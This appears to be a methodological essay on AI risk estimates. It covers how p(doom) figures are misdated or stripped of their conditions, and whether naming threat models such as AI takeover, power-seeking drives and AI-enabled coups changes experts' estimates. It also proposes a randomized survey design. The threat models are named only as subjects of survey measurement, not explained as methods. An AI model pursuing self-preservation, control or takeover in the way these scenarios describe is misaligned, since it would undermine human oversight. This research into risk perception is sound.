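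Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list estimates drawn partly from PauseAI. They give 46% for Christiano, omitting the outcome and the ten-year limit, and 50% for Holden Karnofsky. In 2022 Karnofsky had written that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that transformative AI arrived very soon. If the 50% is the midpoint of that range, Grey and Segerie have presented his statement about which views are reasonable as his own estimate. They do warn readers about missing time limits and inconsistent definitions.

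Estimates are sometimes misdated by years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of about 5% to 50% in a written interview in May 2011, but the figure also circulates with the date May 2025, apparently because someone recorded the date they looked up the interview. Ord's 10% from 2020 circulates with the date October 2023, when a news organisation repeated it. Relying on those dates would place both estimates after ChatGPT's release, and Legg's after every threat model named between 2014 and 2022.

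Lists of these estimates also tend to omit the conditions attached to them. *The Problem* puts the MIRI research leadership's estimate of the chance of extinction at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response". If they thought such a response had a 30% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 20%, their overall estimate would be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20%, or 69%.

AI Impacts' list is more useful for tracing revisions, because it gives the year, outcome and source of each figure. But AI Impacts describes it as an incomplete early draft and last edited it in December 2023. The list also puts Christiano's 10% loss of value, which is not a probability, in its "Probability" column. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts estimates to a yearly risk and leaves out the 10% median from the latest ESPAI round, because that question had no deadline. More compilers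 could do the same, since leaving out such an estimate misleads readers less than inventing a yearly figure for it.

### Who speaks, and to whom

People choose when to state an estimate publicly, and alarm gives them a good reason to do so. Suppose ten of a hundred researchers raise their estimates in a given month and another ten lower theirs. If half of those who raised their estimates post about it, and one in ten of those who lowered theirs does, readers will see five increases and one decrease, although the average estimate may not have changed.

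Palisade's interviews show this kind of selection. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that most who agreed had something to say, and that safety team members were overrepresented. Palisade admits that the sample is selective. It had released 12 of the 22 interviews, so its choice of which to publish first could also have affected the overall impression.

Journalists also select speakers. According to International Business Times, Hinton has said on CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", but interviewers keep asking him for estimates. His frequent answers may reflect how often people ask more than how often he reconsiders the question.

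People may state a higher or lower probability depending on their audience. Coxon claimed that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. The Los Angeles Times notes that some cynics suspect the biggest companies of overstating the danger, because their warnings could attract regulation that keeps out new competitors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers of the Palisade interviews to be suspicious of her, since an AI laboratory pays her salary.

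Cautious estimates can also mislead readers. In the comments on Carlsmith's 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger argued that when researchers present a deliberately modest range, readers remember its lowest number. His example was the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at 1% to 10%, although he believed most specialists would have put it above 10%. If an author later publishes a higher number without this caution, readers will see the estimate rise even though the author's opinion hasn't changed.

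A new job may have a similar effect. In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic seemed to be. He had negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except about his own work, but still expected that informal pressure, confidential information and financial interests might affect what he said. If he publishes a lower estimate than his 2022 figure, or no new estimate, it will be hard for readers to tell how much is due to those pressures and how much to new evidence.

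## Whether the effect of a newly named threat model can be identified

Public statements rarely show why one person's estimate changed, and survey averages show even less. The effect of naming a threat model on a group is

effect = R₁ − R₀,

where R₁ is the group's average estimate of aggregate risk on some later date, and R₀ is what the same people would have answered on that date if nobody had named the scenario. A survey can measure R₁. Nobody can measure R₀, so a before-and-after comparison uses the group's earlier estimate in its place.

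Comparing risk estimates from before and after a threat model is named can get even the direction of its effect wrong. For example, a group's mean estimate might rise from 10% in January to 12% in December, with a new scenario published in March. If news of more capable AI systems would have raised the mean to 13% without the scenario, then the scenario lowered the mean by one point.

### Which estimates fall on either side of each naming

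*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first conference survey ran from 3 May to 28 June 2016 and the second from 16 September to 13 October 2019. Because of a technical error, some people in the second survey received a questionnaire with questions missing, and a corrected one followed in March 2020. For each newly named threat model, the table shows the ESPAI rounds and the closest estimates of total risk from any group, before and after the naming.

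| Threat model | Named | ESPAI rounds on either side | Closest estimates before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | 2014 | None before; 2016 after | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13; ESPAI, 2016 |
| *What failure looks like* | March 2019 | 2016 and 2022 | ESPAI, 2016; Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
| Learned optimization | 2019 | 2016 and 2022 | ESPAI, 2016; Zhang and colleagues, 2019 |
| Multipolar failure | March 2021 | 2016 and 2022 | Scenario survey, August 2020; Bensinger, May 2021 |
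| Goal misgeneralization | 2021–22 | Naming overlapped the 2022 round | Scenario survey, August 2020; Conjecture, April 2023 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2025 | 2024 before; none after | ESPAI, December 2024; summit attendees, February 2026 |
| AI-enabled coups | 2025 | 2024 before; none after | ESPAI, December 2024; summit attendees, February 2026 |

Every pair in the last column differs in the question asked, the kind of group asked, or both. The ESPAI rounds are more alike, but three of the threat models were named between the same two rounds, those of 2016 and 2022. Many other accounts of AI risk appeared in those years. AI Impacts' *A mapping of claims about AI risk* compares 14 texts that set out such accounts, seven of them from 2017 to 2021.

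AI itself also changed a lot. In 2016 the surveyed researchers collectively gave even odds that AI would win at Atari video games by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark in March 2020. Pluribus, a poker program, beat top players in July 2019, about two years before the researchers' even-odds date. Between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, the forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, which Zhang and colleagues think may reflect advances in language models. But the 2016 forecasts also implied that about four of the listed milestones would be reached by January 2022, and only two were. This news could have made a researcher who followed it more worried or less.

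The mean estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome rose from 9% to 14% between the 2016 and 2022 rounds. This five-point rise combines the effects of three newly named scenarios, other writing on AI risk, capability news, changes in who answered, and sampling error. The rise alone does not show how much the scenarios contributed. They could have added eight points while other influences removed three, or they could have had no effect.

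The 2019 survey falls within this gap. Of the 352 people who had answered in 2016, 84 replied again, and Zhang and colleagues could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. But when they analysed the long-run effects of human-level AI, they combined the repeat respondents with the new sample, so their main results do not show whether any individual had changed their estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome.

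### Ideas older than their names

A publication date can be a misleading guide to when a threat model was named. AI Impacts lists a 2017 version of Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI gives people what they ask for and not what they want, but Grace and colleagues cite the argument to 2014, and the 2016 ESPAI questionnaire included a summary of it for some respondents. An analyst who dated the naming to 2017 would count the 2016 answers as "before", although some of those respondents had seen the argument in the questionnaire.

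Researchers also share ideas privately before they publish them. *Threat Model Literature Review* (Kenton, Shah and colleagues, 2022) summarised the main accounts of how AI with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe. One was a model by Rohin Shah, and the review was its "first public writeup". The review came out on 1 November 2022, but Shah's co-authors must have known the model before then. They also wrote that "we were worried about power-seeking 10 years ago". People like them, if surveyed just before Carlsmith's 2021 report, would already have been aware of the power-seeking scenario it described.

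Outside this circle, awareness can lag by many years. The idea of instrumental convergence goes back to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. When Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a paper published in 2025, 63% had at most heard of the term. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted a central part of the idea without being familiar with the term. A later paper introducing them to the term might not change their estimates at all.

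### Shared causes and opposite effects

New capabilities often lead people to write new threat models. Ajeya Cotra's scenario, for example, concerns a model that a company trains first on large amounts of data and then with human feedback on many tasks, a method developers were already using on a smaller scale. Kenton and colleagues criticize Carlsmith's report for ignoring recent progress in machine learning. If authors respond to such criticism, new scenarios will tend to appear soon after technical advances, and the same advances may raise readers' estimates before anyone reads the scenario.

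Higher risk estimates can also lead researchers to name new threat models. A researcher who comes to think catastrophe is more likely has a good reason to write down how it could happen. If many researchers become more worried in the same year, some of them will probably publish new threat models, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that these publications caused the worry.

A new scenario can raise some readers' estimates of total risk and lower others'. Someone who had never considered a gradual loss of control may add three percentage points after reading Christiano's *What failure looks like*. A colleague who had feared a sudden takeover may be convinced by Christiano's argument against one and subtract three. Their average stays the same, although the post changed both estimates. The effects of two scenarios published between the same two surveys can cancel out in the same way.

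Readers may also learn of the objections along with the scenario. Kenton and colleagues list strengths and weaknesses for each threat model they review. They ask, for instance, why governments in Christiano's second scenario would not require humans to keep making military decisions. Someone who first reads about the scenario in that review could end up with a lower risk estimate than someone who reads only the original post, yet a survey would record both as knowing of the scenario.

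### How large a change the surveys could detect

Even if none of these problems existed, most surveys would be too small to detect the effect of one scenario. The change in a group's mean is the share of the group that newly hears of the scenario multiplied by the average change among those people. If 10% hear of it and each raises her estimate by five percentage points, the mean rises by

0.10 × 5 = 0.5 points.

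The median might not change at all, so a researcher who looked only at averages would probably conclude that the scenario had no effect, even though everyone who heard of it had changed their mind.

Sampling error in surveys of safety researchers is many times larger than this. For two independent surveys with n₁ and n₂ respondents and the same standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between their means is

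σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

With 75 people in one survey, 59 in the other and a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points. An observed difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 10 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The test would still miss a true change of that size about half the time. The true change would have to be nearly 14 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

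These are the sizes of the 2020 scenario survey and the published 2026 summit sample. The assumed standard deviation is a little cautious, since the standard deviation of the summit answers was about 24 points, which would lower the threshold to about eight points. The mean estimates were 23% and 34%, so the 11-point difference would just pass the test. But passing would show only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the two surveys asked about different outcomes.

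Larger samples reduce sampling error slowly. For a difference of half a point to reach the 95% threshold, each survey would need about 24,000 respondents, more than the roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023. Even a sample that large would not separate the scenario's effect from that of capability news.

### Two ways to estimate what would have happened

Economists and epidemiologists often have to estimate the effect of an event that they could not assign at random. One of their methods, the interrupted time series, uses many measurements from before the event to establish a trend and projects that trend forward. The difference between the projection and the later measurements is the estimated effect. In its usual form, the analyst fits

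Rₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − t₀)Dₜ,

where Rₜ is the mean estimate at time t, t₀ is the date of naming, and Dₜ is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. Here a and b describe the earlier trend, c is the sudden jump at the naming, and d is any change in the slope.

The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued and that nothing else relevant happened at about the same time. For threat models named in 2019 and 2021, ESPAI has only one earlier round, so there is no trend to project. Threat models named in 2025 are the first with several earlier rounds of the same question. Over three rounds, the mean answer to the general version of the extinction question rose from 15.7% in 2022 to 18.3% in 2024. A straight line through the three means reaches about 20% in December 2026. If a new round gave 23%, the three-point difference would be the estimated effect of whatever had changed since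 2024.

That projection is fragile because only 149 people answered the 2022 question. Their mean could easily be two points too high or too low, and correcting such an error would move the projection to about 18% or 22%. The second assumption fails too. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since become good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. Monthly surveys would make the projection more reliable but would not solve this second problem. People also learn of a threat model gradually, so its effect would mostly appear as a change in slope, which steady capability progress could also produce.

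A second method, difference-in-differences, uses a comparison group. Comparing people who know a threat model with people who don't at a single date would not be enough. In Field's survey, experts who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, and worried people have more reason to read the literature. Difference-in-differences removes any constant difference between groups by comparing how much each one changed:

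effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the comparison group).

If safety researchers' risk estimate rises from 30% to 36% after a scenario is named, while that of machine-learning authors who have not heard of the scenario rises from 10% to 13%, the estimated effect of the naming is three percentage points (6 − 3). This assumes that without the naming, both groups' estimates would have changed by the same number of percentage points. If they would instead have changed by the same proportion, the naming appears to have lowered the safety researchers' estimate, because theirs rose by 20% and the machine-learning authors' rose by 30%.

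No existing pair of surveys convincingly meets the assumption. Safety researchers follow new AI systems more closely than most conference authors do, so capability news would probably affect the two groups differently. Surveys of the two groups have also used different questions and been run at different times.

ESPAI asks respondents how much thought they have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Comparing those who answered "a great deal" with those who answered "very little" within a single survey would not reliably isolate the effect of a newly named threat model. Someone who reads about the threat model may move from the second group to the first without changing her estimate. Analysts could not detect the move, because each round mostly surveys new people.

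Kestin and Soares surveyed the same people before and after the Harvard book talk. The average rise was 12 points among those who had already heard a little and three points among those who had heard a great deal. The nine-point difference measures the effect of hearing unfamiliar arguments only if the two groups were equally easy to persuade, which is unlikely. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior familiarity only after the talk, when an hour of discussion could have changed people's impression of how much they had known.

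A third option, if someone publishes a threat model while a survey is open, is to compare early and late respondents. The 2022 ESPAI round lasted more than seven weeks, which is long enough to do this. The comparison would avoid most of the problems with capability news, but few conference authors would hear of a new paper within weeks. People who answer only after several reminders may also hold different views from those who reply at once.

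### A study that could measure the effect

Random assignment solves the problem that these methods are meant to work around. If researchers randomly choose who reads about a scenario first, any differences between the groups in earlier opinions or in the news they follow should be due to chance. Field used a design close to this, randomly giving experts one of four texts. Three were by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk, served as a baseline. Participants rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale before and after reading. Field found a slight trend towards concern but no significant effect.

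The study was too small to support Field's suggestion that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If two groups of that size differed by less than about 0.7 points on the five-point scale, a simple comparison of their final answers could not distinguish the difference from chance. The texts also contained arguments many participants may already have known, and Field did not ask for probabilities or contact people again later.

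A better study would use a threat model that hardly anyone had read about. Organisers could ask authors for a neutral summary of a paper several months before publication, then randomly divide participants into three groups. The first would read the summary after one month, the second after four months, and the third when the study ended. While one group read it, the others would read something unrelated of similar length. Everyone would answer the same questions at the start, after three months and after nine months. The mean estimates of total risk might look like this (the numbers are invented):

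| Group | Start | Month 3 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the summary in month 1 | 15% | 19% | 20% |
| Reads the summary in month 4 | 15% | 16% | 20% |
| Reads the summary after the study | 15% | 16% | 18% |

At month 3, only the first group has read the summary, and its mean is three points higher than the others'. The one-point rise in the other groups comes from outside news. By month 9, the first group is only two points above the group that has not yet read the summary, so part of the effect has faded. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would have shown a five-point rise and no fading.

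Each questionnaire should first ask about total risk, because listing scenarios beforehand could change the answer through the unpacking effect. Participants would then divide that risk among several existing scenarios and "other scenarios". Their answers would show whether the new scenario's share came from "other scenarios", from older scenarios or from "no catastrophe", and whether the ratios between older scenarios stayed the same.

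The organisers would also have to measure awareness, and people sometimes claim to recognise things they have never heard of. Mixing invented names with real ones gives an estimate of how often this happens. If 40% claim to know the real scenario and 10% claim to know a decoy, the corrected share is

(0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33, or 33%.

This assumes that people who don't know the real scenario claim to know it as often as they claim to know the decoy. Since people can know an idea without knowing its name, researchers should then briefly describe the scenario and ask whether they had considered anything like it.

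Awareness matters because some people in the first group will forget the summary and some in the others will hear of the scenario elsewhere. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the others know of the scenario at month 3, the summary has changed awareness for 60% of participants. A three-point difference in mean estimates then implies an average effect of 3 / 0.6, or five points, on the people whose awareness the summary changed. This calculation assumes that the summary affects estimates only by making people aware of the scenario, so the summary should not argue for the scenario.

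Such a study needs far fewer participants than a comparison of separate surveys because it asks the same people repeatedly. If the standard deviation is 28 points and the correlation between first and later answers is 0.8, about 180 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at month 3. Detecting a three-point difference would require about 490 per group, or nearly 1,500 in total. That is more than the 2025 head count of the whole AI safety field, so the organisers would have to include other AI researchers.

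AI Impacts describes sending $50 each to about 2,000 people for one survey, a total of $100,000. At that rate, paying the same 1,500 people to answer three questionnaires would cost $225,000, before allowing for dropouts. A smaller study could detect only large effects, so finding none would not rule out smaller ones.

Asking about a scenario also makes people aware of it. A participant who sees an unfamiliar name in the first questionnaire may look it up, which would expose the comparison groups too early. The organisers could reduce this problem by asking most people about awareness only in the last questionnaire, and by asking a random quarter of each group only for their total risk estimate until then. If that quarter's estimates changed less than those of people who divided the risk among scenarios, the questions would have influenced the answers. This design would still not remove the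 effect of asking about AI catastrophe at all, since any question about it may prompt some participants to read about it for the first time.

Participants could tell colleagues in another group about the summary. Assigning whole organisations rather than individuals to groups would limit this, but the study would then need many more participants, because people who work together often think alike. If the full paper were published before month 9, participants in any group could read it, so its authors would have to agree to wait.

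Such a study would measure how people respond to a short summary that researchers asked them to read. Outside a study, people hear of a threat model because an author they trust wrote about it, because friends are arguing about it, or because an accident has made it look plausible. The effect could be larger or smaller then. The result would also apply only to the scenario tested. For example, a description of AI-enabled coups might change estimates more than another account of how training produces the wrong goals. Repeating the study with several new papers, including some about ways to prevent a catastrophe, would show how much the effect varies.
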